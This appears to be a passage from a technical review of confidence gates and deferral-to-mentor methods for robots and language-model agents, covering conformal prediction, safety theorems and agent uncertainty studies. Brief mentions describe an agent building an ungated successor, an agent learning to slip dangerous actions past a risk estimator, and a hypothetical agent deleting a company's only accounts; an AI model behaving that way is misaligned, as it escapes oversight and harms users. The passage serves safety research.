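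Duan and colleagues also asked two experts to compare the first model's answers with those of the original Llama on 50 prompts. One expert preferred the new model's answers on 26 prompts and the original's on 21, while the other preferred the new model's on 25 and the original's on 10. A comparison with a model trained on an ordinary reward model would have shown whether these preferences were due to the new reward model.

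## Blocking actions when confidence is too low

A confidence gate blocks a doubtful action however large the reward, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh an uncertainty penalty. A gate needs a score that measures confidence, a threshold the score must reach, and a fallback for when it doesn't. For the delivery robot at dusk, the score was the estimated probability that the way was clear, the threshold was 0.9, and the fallback was to stop or call an operator.

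### When danger is rare

Suppose a robot takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Its gate stops 80% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the harmless ones, so it catches 8 dangerous actions, misses 2, and stops about 50 harmless ones. If every stop calls an operator for help, about six in seven of the roughly 58 calls will be false alarms.

Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on the losses from dangerous actions and from the fallback. If a dangerous action causes a loss of h and each use of the fallback causes a loss of f, the gate prevents a loss of 8h and causes a loss of about 58f, so it is worthwhile if h is more than about 7 times f. If only 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the gate is just as accurate but has fewer dangerous actions to block. It then prevents a loss of 0.8h on average and causes a loss of about 51f, so h has to be more than 63 times f.

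A stricter threshold might catch 95% of the dangerous actions but also stop 20% of the harmless ones. With 10 dangerous actions, it would catch 1.5 more of them on average and stop about 150 more harmless ones, or about 100 for each additional dangerous action it catches.

### A car at an intersection

In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) trained a simulated car to cross intersections with up to four other vehicles. Four times a second, the car chose whether to take the right of way, give way or follow one of the other vehicles. It earned 1 point for reaching the other side and lost 1 for a collision and a little for jerky driving.

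Ten networks estimate the Q-value of each action. Each estimate is the sum of a trained network and a second network whose random weights never change. In familiar situations, training cancels out the random part, so the ten estimates agree. In situations that rarely come up in training, the random parts remain and the estimates differ. The gate's score is

score = standard deviation of the ten Q-values / their mean

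so a lower score means higher confidence. The car takes the action with the highest mean among those that score below 0.2. If every action scores too high, it falls back on an emergency version of giving way.

To set the threshold, Hoel and colleagues measured the score while the trained car drove in familiar traffic. The score averaged about 0.04 for the chosen actions and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so a threshold of 0.2 would rarely block an action in such traffic. They leave a more systematic way of choosing the threshold to future work.

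Without the gate, the trained car had occasional collisions in 100 test episodes with familiar traffic. With the gate it had none, although that result can't rule out a true collision rate of up to about 3%. In one collision without the gate, the car braked too late, and the networks' disagreement had risen well before the impact.

Hoel and colleagues then raised the other vehicles' speeds from the 8 to 12 metres per second they had aimed for in training to as much as 20. The gate prevented most of the collisions, and the car used its fallback in more episodes as the traffic got faster. In one case, the networks predicted that the car would get across before a vehicle approaching at 20 metres per second. As the car neared the point where it had to brake, the score rose above 0.2 for every action, and the fallback stopped the car in time.

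The gate may not explain all of the improvement, because the fallback could also brake harder. Normal actions could slow the car by at most 5 metres per second squared and had to build up to that gradually. The fallback could brake at 10, with no limit on how suddenly. From a speed of 10 metres per second, the car needs about 15 metres to stop under the normal limits and 5 under the fallback's. Two alternatives that Hoel and colleagues did not test might also have avoided some collisions. One is a car without a gate that can brake as hard as the fallback when giving way. The other is a car that brakes hard whenever another vehicle exceeds 12 metres per second, which requires no confidence estimate.

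The score also depends on how highly the networks rate an action, not just on how much they disagree about it. With the same standard deviation of 0.04, an action worth 0.8 scores 0.05 and passes, while an action worth 0.1 scores 0.4 and fails. Some of the actions the gate blocked may therefore have been ones the networks already rated as poor.

A gate also has to act while the fallback can still work. The gate in *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) checks several steps ahead. A person labels dangerous states, and four networks learn to predict those labels. Before each action, the program simulates the next few steps, averages the networks' predicted probabilities of catastrophe for each step, and takes the highest average. Suppose the averages for three steps are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60, and the threshold is 0.5. The gate blocks the first action, even though that step is safe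 in itself, and a planner chooses a replacement that leads away from the danger.

Xu and colleagues report fewer catastrophes than with an earlier method that didn't look ahead. Their agent also explored differently and received different penalties for approaching danger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead. Because the gate averages the four predictions, disagreement among them isn't enough to block an action. For example, predictions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.3, so the gate allows the action.

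### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Hoel and colleagues chose the 0.2 threshold by judgement. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that instead calculates the threshold from examples, so that the system errs no more often than the engineer allows. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide when a robot should ask what a person meant. In one task, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

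A language model writes four possible next steps for a robot, and the program adds a fifth option for "none of these". The model then chooses among the five lettered options, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as that option's confidence score. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose among the remaining options.

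To set the threshold, Ren and colleagues collect example tasks with known answers and record the probability that the model gave to the right option in each. Suppose nine examples give 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, and the robot may discard the right option in at most 20% of tasks. The threshold is the probability at this position in the list:

position = (number of examples + 1) × (1 − allowed error rate), rounded up

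Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.30. A new task of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of ten places: above 0.95, between two neighbouring examples, or below 0.10. The robot discards the right option only if the task falls into one of the two lowest, which happens 20% of the time.

This argument holds even if the confidence scores are poor. A bad model gives the right options low probabilities, so the threshold drops, more options pass and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of what they stood for. It still met a target of 85%, but it needed help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

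Each step in a longer task depends on the ones before it, so Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one example and use the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step.

Ren and colleagues tested the method, KnowNo, on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. A simpler rule adds options from the most probable down until their total probability reaches a set level. They tuned this rule to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did.

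| Task and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | – | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan but needed a lot of help. Both rules used the same confidence scores, so the drop in questions came from a better way of turning those scores into decisions.

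The confidence scores may have contributed little in the kitchen tasks. If a robot asked for help in a random 67% of those tasks, showed the person every option, and otherwise followed its first choice, which was right 62% of the time, it would choose the right plan in 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.62, or 87%, of tasks, the same as KnowNo. The comparison is a little unfair to KnowNo, which offered the person about two options instead of five and sometimes discarded the right one before asking. But Ren and colleagues didn't test a robot that asked at random, so their results don't show that KnowNo asked at the right times.

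The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the examples and the person answers correctly. If the robot moves to a home where people give vaguer instructions, the right option may fall below the threshold much more often than planned. The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan, not whether the robot completes it. The kitchen robot chose the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%.

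The guaranteed rate is also an average over all tasks. A robot that is right in 95% of easy tasks and 55% of hard ones meets an 85% target if three-quarters of the tasks are easy. The rate also counts all errors equally, whether the robot misjudges someone's taste in snacks or puts a metal bowl in the microwave.

### Why an agent needs a mentor

Conformal prediction needs examples with known answers, and an agent in a new environment may not survive collecting them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, and an agent that learns only by trying cannot know which in advance. Several groups have therefore studied agents that can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human operator or a policy known to be safe. They prove theorems about how safe such an agent can be and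 how much help it needs.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it learns. The agent keeps enough of the most probable models to cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%, and judges each policy by the worst result that any of them predicts. If even the best policy has a worst case of zero reward, a mentor takes over. The agent also defers, with some randomness, when the mentor seems likely to earn much more.

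Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent probably never causes an event that hasn't happened before. The event might be a fire that nobody thought to warn the agent about. For any such event, consider a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as there has been no fire, this disaster model and the true one have predicted the same observations, so no evidence can count against the disaster model alone. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the disaster model in mind. Causing a fire then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The bound is

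probability of never being the first to cause the event ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / initial probability of the disaster model

If the disaster model starts with a probability of 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999. An agent this pessimistic has to take very improbable models seriously.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin and one gives twice as much reward, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

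The proof requires the true world to be among the models the agent considers. The agent must also be able to recognise the event within a set amount of computing time, although its designers needn't know how to describe the event. The mentor has to be trustworthy, because the theorem allows the mentor to cause the event. In practice, the agent can run only with very simple sets of models.

### A simpler gate on predicted value

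Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use an ordinary average instead of the worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, for some large number L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. The mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below.

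If the agent gives a probability p to receiving −L forever, its predicted value is at most

1 × (1 − p) + (−L) × p = 1 − (L + 1)p

With L = 999, the value falls to −1 when p reaches 0.002. The gate therefore blocks the agent once the estimated chance of permanent disaster reaches 0.2%, and a larger L makes the gate stricter.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause an event that a short enough computer program can detect. Each extra bit in the program doubles the required L. The agent also hands over to a mentor at random moments to learn, and does this less often over time. In the version they analyse, the chance of starting one of these handovers is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

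Unlike Cohen and Hutter, they also prove how fast the agent catches up with its best mentor. Roughly, the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse grows a little faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. But the bound contains the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), and the quantity it limits can't exceed T anyway. With L = 999, the bound is therefore uninformative until the agent has taken more than 10²⁰ steps.

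The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and it can't tell good novelty from bad, so the gate blocks even good results if they are new and none of its mentors could achieve them. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without a gate, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell use no model of the world. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances for each action, so even small risks add up. If 5,000 actions each carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.999^5000, or less than 1%.

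They assume that advice carries over between similar situations:

extra risk from using advice given in a similar situation ≤ constant × distance between the two situations

Even so, their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent in the others. The agent never asks about most regions, so it has to guess there, and the small risks from its wrong guesses multiply as above.

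The second theorem adds the assumption that the mentor's rule for choosing actions is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn. Before taking an action proposed by its learned policy, the agent finds the nearest situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor instead. This is a confidence gate that uses distance as its score. As the number of steps T grows, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks fall to zero.

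However, the bound on the share of steps with a question can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound after T steps shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)), leaving out constants and logarithms. After a million steps, this factor is 0.10 when n is 1 and 0.72 when n is 10. For an agent that needs many numbers to describe what it sees, the theorem guarantees that questions become rare only after a very large number of steps.

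A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, since an agent that does nothing may also avoid it. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that must also earn reward in environments where some actions can't be undone. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that ruins its prospects early doesn't succeed just by doing its best afterward. The agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both fall to zero, again assuming that advice carries over between similar situations. Progress is still slow when there are many dimensions.

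### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a gate that can check actions proposed by any agent. The gate calculates the probability of each of many theories of the world, given the data. It then uses the highest prediction of harm from any plausible theory, rather than the average across theories, because the true theory might be one of the less probable ones.

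The method ranks theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. In this example, the gate blocks actions whose probability of harm is above 5%.

| Theory | Probability | Share of the total so far | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 2% |
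| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 60% |

The average prediction is 4.2%, so a gate based on the average allows the action. With α = 0.04, all three theories are plausible and the highest prediction is 60%, so the gate blocks the action. With α = 0.1, theory C no longer counts as plausible, and the gate allows the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest plausible prediction is never below the true probability of harm for any action. This requires α to be smaller than δ times the initial probability of the true theory. If the true theory isn't on the list, its initial probability is zero and there is no guarantee.

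One test of the gate used a game with ten actions and 1,024 possible theories. The agent sought high rewards, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With all the theories equally probable at the start, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, gates with α close to zero, as the guarantee requires, rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely set off an explosion but collected little reward. Gates with intermediate values of α performed slightly better or slightly worse than the simple average.

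The test also shows that the risks of allowed actions add up. One version had the true theory and blocked every action with more than a 10% chance of an explosion. Its agent still died often, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. The threshold for a single action therefore has to be much lower than the total risk the designer will accept.

Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems that keep the gate from being practical. Nobody knows how to calculate the probabilities efficiently for realistic theories, or how to limit the gate's overcaution. An agent might also learn to propose dangerous actions that the risk estimator misses.

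### When no fallback is safe

A gate can make things worse if the fallback is more dangerous than the action it blocks. Suppose a self-driving car is on a motorway, where changing lanes has a 2% chance of causing a crash and stopping in its lane has a 5% chance. A gate that requires 99% confidence that an action is safe would block the lane change and raise the risk from 2% to 5%. Handing control to the driver may not help either, because a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in the ten seconds a driver might need to take over.

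Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and the reward for abstaining is always 0. They prove that an agent that always acts on the first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent can't explore safely, and the best it can do is abstain every time, without ever learning whether acting would have been safe.

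When the mix of situations stays the same, a cautious agent can bring its average shortfall, compared with always making the right choice, down to zero. It acts only in situations fairly close to a familiar one where acting is known to help, and it stops acting wherever the results show that acting does harm. But the theorem assumes that abstaining is always safe, and stopping a car on a motorway may not be. If stopping could also end in disaster, the agent would again have to choose between two options with unknown outcomes and nobody to ask.

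A mentor can have the same problem, because they may have to take over in a dangerous position they would never have driven into. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that each mentor inherits the results of others' earlier actions. SOOPER, the method for the remote-controlled car, deals with this by checking before each action whether its safe policy could still take over afterwards. Similarly, a gate for a motorway car would have to keep a safe way out available, such as a clear hard shoulder, and act before the car passes it.

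### Unequal effects

Blocking low-confidence actions can raise average accuracy while leaving some groups worse off. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. They found that declining can widen the accuracy gap between groups, and that average accuracy alone does not show this.

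This can happen when a classifier relies on a shortcut. In a hypothetical example, a classifier recognises cows partly by the grass around them, and 100 of its 1,000 test photos show cows on beaches. It confidently misclassifies many of these. On the beach cows it gets right, its confidence is low because the animal and the background point to different answers, so the gate withholds many correct answers.

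| Photos | Right before the gate | Withheld: right | Withheld: wrong | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 usual | 810 (90%) | 30 | 70 | 780 of 800 (98%) |
| 100 beach | 60 (60%) | 30 | 10 | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 870 (87%) | 60 | 80 | 810 of 860 (94%) |

Overall accuracy rises by 7 points, but accuracy on the beach photos falls by 10, and the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to almost 48. Changing the threshold may not fix this, because the confidence scores rank the beach photos badly.

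*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey that summarises work by Jones and colleagues, reports that a classifier's accuracy on each group before any gate is added is a strong indicator of how large the accuracy gap between groups will become. Jones and colleagues found that gates can work well on classifiers that are already equally accurate for every group. To train such classifiers, they used group distributionally robust optimization, which concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. This method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and training with less of this information remains an open problem.

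Even if the answers that pass the gate were equally accurate for both groups, the gate could still burden one group more. In the example, it withholds answers for 40% of the beach photos and 11% of the others. If these were medical scans and the fallback was to wait for a specialist, patients in the smaller group would have to wait almost four times as often as other patients.

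## Confidence checks on the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text. To process a customer's return of a jacket, it might write a command that looks up the order, read the result, ask the customer a question and then write a command that issues the refund. Other software carries out each command, so a confidence gate can check the command before it runs, as KnowNo did with a robot's next step. KnowNo's robot chose among five lettered options, but an agent with tools can write almost any command, and one wrong name or amount can make the command wrong.

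An agent's task can run to dozens of steps, so even small error rates add up. The errors are also linked, because every step builds on the text before it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even perfectly calibrated confidence at every step doesn't determine the chance that the whole task succeeds. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each right 90% of the time, and reports 90% confidence at each one. If the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time. If all the errors fall in the same tenth of tasks, it succeeds 90% of the time, and if each step fails in a different tenth, it never succeeds.

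Some steps also can't be undone. An agent that opens the wrong web page can go back, but one that has sent a payment or deleted the only copy of a file usually can't. A confidence check has to catch those steps before the software runs them.

### Signals of doubt

The confidence signal that takes the least compute is the probability that the model assigns to each token of a command. Suppose a payment command has 20 tokens. The model assigns a probability of 0.99 to 19 of them, but only 0.5 to the token that selects the account. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.96, which hides the uncertainty about the account. Their product is 0.41, which reflects that uncertainty, but the product also falls with every extra token, so long commands score low even when they are correct.

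A program can also sample several actions, or several whole runs, and measure how much they agree. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compares the types of action in each run. If one run looks up an order and refunds it, and another looks up the order and exchanges it, they share one action type out of three and score 0.33. Another score in the paper uses a second model to judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. Repeating a real task could pay the same refund several times, so comparing whole runs requires a simulator or a test copy of the database.

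A prompt is enough to get a model to state its confidence, but that confidence can be about different things, such as whether the next step will be useful or whether the whole task will succeed. The last signal is the model's internal activations, which CARE used to judge majority answers. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes MICE, a 2025 method that uses internal signals to estimate whether a tool call is correct, then runs the call or abstains. The experiments below all used signals other than internal activations.

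### ReDAct: handing doubtful steps to a larger model

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, use a larger model as the fallback. At each step, a small model reasons about the situation and then writes an action of L tokens. The program computes

uncertainty = −(1/L) × Σ log(probability of each token)

If the result is above a threshold, the program discards the action. The large model then reasons from scratch and chooses an action, which the program always accepts.

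Piatrashyn and colleagues score the agent's action rather than its reasoning because the reasoning gave a weaker signal. They ran Qwen3-80B on 100 tasks and had GPT-5.2 label each of the 2,411 steps as sensible or not. Token scores for the action distinguished sensible steps from the rest with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for the reasoning. Semantic entropy, which needs several samples, reached 0.67. They used the same 100 tasks to set the threshold, aiming for about five calls to the large model per task.

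The main test used 400 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text environment in which an agent might have to find an object, heat it and put it away within 50 steps. The table shows the results for Qwen3-80B with GPT-5.2 as the large model.

| Agent | Success rate | Calls to GPT-5.2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| Random steps handed over | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
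| Uncertain steps handed over | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45.21 |

ReDAct matched GPT-5.2's success rate with about 15% as many calls and a little over a third of the cost. But handing over steps at random achieved 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained, so most of the improvement came from letting GPT-5.2 take some of the steps, regardless of which ones. With 400 tasks, the remaining 3.8 points could be due to chance.

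Handing over to the large model when the small one was uncertain still worked better than handing over at random, though, with every pair of models and in a second environment, MiniGrid. There, the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. ReDAct succeeded in 95.0% of 200 tasks with 697 calls to GPT-5.2, while random hand-overs succeeded in 93.0% with 892 calls. With Llama-3.3-70B as the small model on ALFWorld, ReDAct made about 30% more calls to the large model than the random version did, which may explain part of its advantage there.

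Most of the ALFWorld hand-overs came late in a task. The small model becomes less certain as it gets further off course, so the large model often takes over after the mistakes have happened. Handing over the late steps of every long run might work as well without a confidence estimate, but Piatrashyn and colleagues didn't test this. Their experiments measured only success within 50 steps, so they don't show whether ReDAct would stop a harmful action.

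### Doubt comes too late

A gate would be more useful if uncertainty rose before a run went wrong. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The models searched the web to answer 646 difficult questions and stated their confidence at every step. They made eight attempts at each question, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt.

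At the final step, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the token-probability scores exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Training a classifier on five signals together didn't help. The largest model, Kimi K2.6, had the most informative stated confidence halfway through, but its AUROC was only 0.67.

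Stopping every run with a stated confidence below 80% at the halfway point would have caught 62% of the failures. But only 68% of the stopped runs would have failed, compared with 62% of all runs, so this check would have done little better than stopping runs at random. At the final step, 95% of the runs below the same threshold failed, but they accounted for only 46% of all failures.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction as they search, since confidence in a line of search that the agent later drops has little to do with its final answer. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, agents dropped at least one line of search for another in 87% of runs, and did so an average of 8.5 times per run. For questions of medium difficulty, one model's AUROC rose from 0.54 just before its last change of direction to 0.82 five steps after it. This comparison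 can't isolate the effect of changing direction, because the later steps are also closer to the end of the run, when confidence becomes more informative anyway.

The prompt may also have contributed. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues asked how likely the next step was to find useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. They also tried two prompts about the final answer with one model on two of the question sets, and the early signal was still weak.

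Stated confidence was more informative on 89 command-line tasks, where AUROCs halfway through a task ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Agents changed direction less often on these tasks, probably because each command can alter files that later commands depend on. The higher AUROCs are encouraging for gates, since an agent that changes files can do lasting damage.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One made the agent pause and rethink whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The other let the agent finish, and if its final confidence was below 90%, restarted the task and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three question sets. They didn't compare it with restarting regardless of confidence, so the extra attempts may account for some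 of the gain. Restarting is also safe only because a web search leaves nothing to undo; it wouldn't reverse an action such as paying the wrong supplier.

An outside monitor may give earlier warning of trouble than an agent's stated confidence. In a small test on BrowseComp, a second model watched one agent for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. By the end, stated confidence was better, at 0.93 against 0.81.

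### Scores that point the wrong way

Confidence scores can be unreliable even after a run has finished. Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, and on multi-step function calls. They measured how well each score separated successful runs from failed ones.

Token probabilities did worst. In 91 of 240 combinations of score, model and task set, the AUROC was below 0.5, so failed runs tended to have higher confidence than successful ones. If the scores contained no information, about 120 combinations would fall below 0.5. Many of the 91 could be due to chance, because some combinations had fewer than 20 successes or failures. But the whole 95% interval was below 0.5 in 21 combinations, and chance would produce only about six.

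One of these scores takes the average token probability at each step and keeps the lowest value in the run. For GPT-4o-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.72 on the shop's tasks and 0.24 on the telecom company's. A gate tuned on the shop's tasks would therefore be more likely to block a successful run than a failed one if it were used on the telecom company's tasks.

Asking the model whether its finished run had succeeded usually worked better and needed only one extra model call. The probability the model gave to "True" had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on the function calls, but only 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks.

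Agreement among whole runs was often the best signal. The score based on a second model's judgement reached 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks but fell to 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on the telecom tasks. GPT-4o-mini failed 89% of those tasks, so the second model was mostly comparing failed runs with each other. During a task, a gate could resample only the next action, which gave an AUROC of at most 0.59 in a test with one model on the airline tasks.

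### Confidence against a step counter

Long runs fail more often, so a confidence score can seem to predict failure just because it changes with the number of steps. Lin and colleagues therefore compared an agent's confidence with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-32B, answered 300 questions in up to six steps each, and at every step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right.

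The stated probability had an AUROC of 0.59 and a calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.56 and 0.046 for the step counter. The comparison slightly favours the counter because Lin and colleagues fitted it to the outcomes of other runs. Once they recalibrated the stated probability in the same way, the two did about equally well. The agent's estimate also drifted from 17 points too low at the first step to 32 points too high at the sixth, which average calibration does not show.

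The product of the agent's confidence in each step so far had a better AUROC of 0.63. It was the only score available during a run whose ranking advantage over the step counter remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, both the stated probability and the running product had Brier scores about 0.05 worse than the counter's. Lin and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the agent's own confidence across four models and tasks of up to 50 steps.

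The evidence is strongest for using an agent's stated confidence in its finished answer, at least for research questions. Agreement among whole runs is also often useful when an engineer has the budget to repeat the task and can do so safely. Before using a confidence score for a decision in the middle of a task, an engineer should check that it outperforms a step counter on the same kind of task.

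### Training an agent to act, ask or decline

In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information or say that it can't help.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make an uncertainty gate less effective. In one experiment, rewarding Qwen3-4B for right choices made it slightly more accurate but also more confident in its mistakes. The share of its wrong decisions that had low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%, so a gate that blocked only high-uncertainty decisions would miss more than two-thirds of the mistakes instead of about one-third.

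Their method, TRUST, adds uncertainty to the reward:

reward = format score + answer score + c × decision score

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(P_wrong − P_right) / 0.1))

P_wrong and P_right are the average perplexities of the model's wrong and right decisions on the same question. Perplexity is the exponential of the uncertainty measure used in ReDAct, so it is higher when the model is less certain. The decision score is 3 for the right choice, 2 for a similar one and 1 for any other.

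If wrong decisions have a perplexity of 1.4 and right ones 1.2, c is 0.88, and the last term is 2.64 for the right choice and 0.88 for a clearly wrong one. If the perplexities are swapped, c is 0.12, and the last term falls to 0.36 and 0.12. The reward for choosing well is therefore weakest when the model is more confident in its wrong choices, which seems to be when it most needs correction.

TRUST nevertheless worked better than ordinary training on When2Call, a benchmark for these four choices.

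| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Unsupported tool calls | False direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary rewards | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% |

Training with TRUST made a model's right and wrong decisions easier to tell apart by their uncertainty, but the model also called unsupported tools three times as often as one trained the ordinary way. A more accurate model isn't necessarily safer, because an unsupported call may do more harm than a wrong answer if the tool can move money or delete files.

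### Predicting failure and preventing harm

Bouchard and Chauhan scored runs that had already finished, and Lin and colleagues recorded confidence during runs without acting on it, so neither study shows that intervening would have helped. Suppose two runs each have a 40% chance of failing. In one, asking the user a question would cut the risk to 5%. In the other, the agent has already sent the payment, and asking would change nothing. A gate based only on risk would flag both runs or neither. Lin and colleagues discuss a proposal to estimate how much an intervention would improve the outcome, and to intervene only when the improvement outweighs the drawbacks of intervening.

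Piatrashyn and colleagues acted on uncertainty during the task, as did Li and colleagues in their comparison of rethinking and restarting. Both studies measured success and resource use, but not harm. Among the studies in this section, only Liu and colleagues counted a harmful kind of error during the run, namely irreversible actions that the simulated environment accepted without the required authorization.

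### An agent that is confident and harmful

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent decides to delete a folder called "old", which holds the only copy of the company's accounts. The model gives every token of the command a probability near 1, writes the same command in all five samples, and states 97% confidence. A check that blocks low-confidence commands would let this one through, whichever of these scores it used. Raising the threshold enough to block it would also block the agent's best commands, because they score no higher.

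These scores measure how strongly the model favours an action or its estimate of the action's chance of success. Something valuable in the folder doesn't change the scores if the model has no information about it. The scores would also stay high if the agent had information about the accounts and was pursuing an aim the user didn't share.

A check on consequences is based on what an action would change and whether the change could be undone. Deleting the only copy of a folder fails this check however confident the agent is. The check can still be wrong, because it depends on knowing that no other copy exists, but it doesn't require the agent to doubt itself.

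Liu and colleagues provide the nearest thing to a measured comparison of the two approaches. Their controller, SURE-Act, predicts what will happen if the agent asks the user, searches for information, makes a reversible change or makes an irreversible one. To train it, they copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, forced each allowed type of action for one turn and let the agent finish the task. They scored each of the 3,115 outcomes as

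utility = task success − interaction cost − critical error

where a critical error is an unauthorized irreversible action. They then compared 18 rules for choosing the next type of action. The table shows how much some of them gained over always making the best single choice.

| Rule | Average gain in utility |
|---|---|
| Predicted consequences (SURE-Act) | +0.0092 |
| Stated confidence, adjusted for cost | +0.0024 |
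| Agreement among samples | −0.0073 |
| Token entropy | −0.0094 |
| Stated confidence | −0.0111 |

Even SURE-Act achieved only about 8% of the 0.1107 gain that perfect knowledge of the outcomes would have given. Its lead over cost-adjusted stated confidence could be due to the particular tasks in the test, and it gained nothing over the best single choice on 89 unfamiliar kinds of task.

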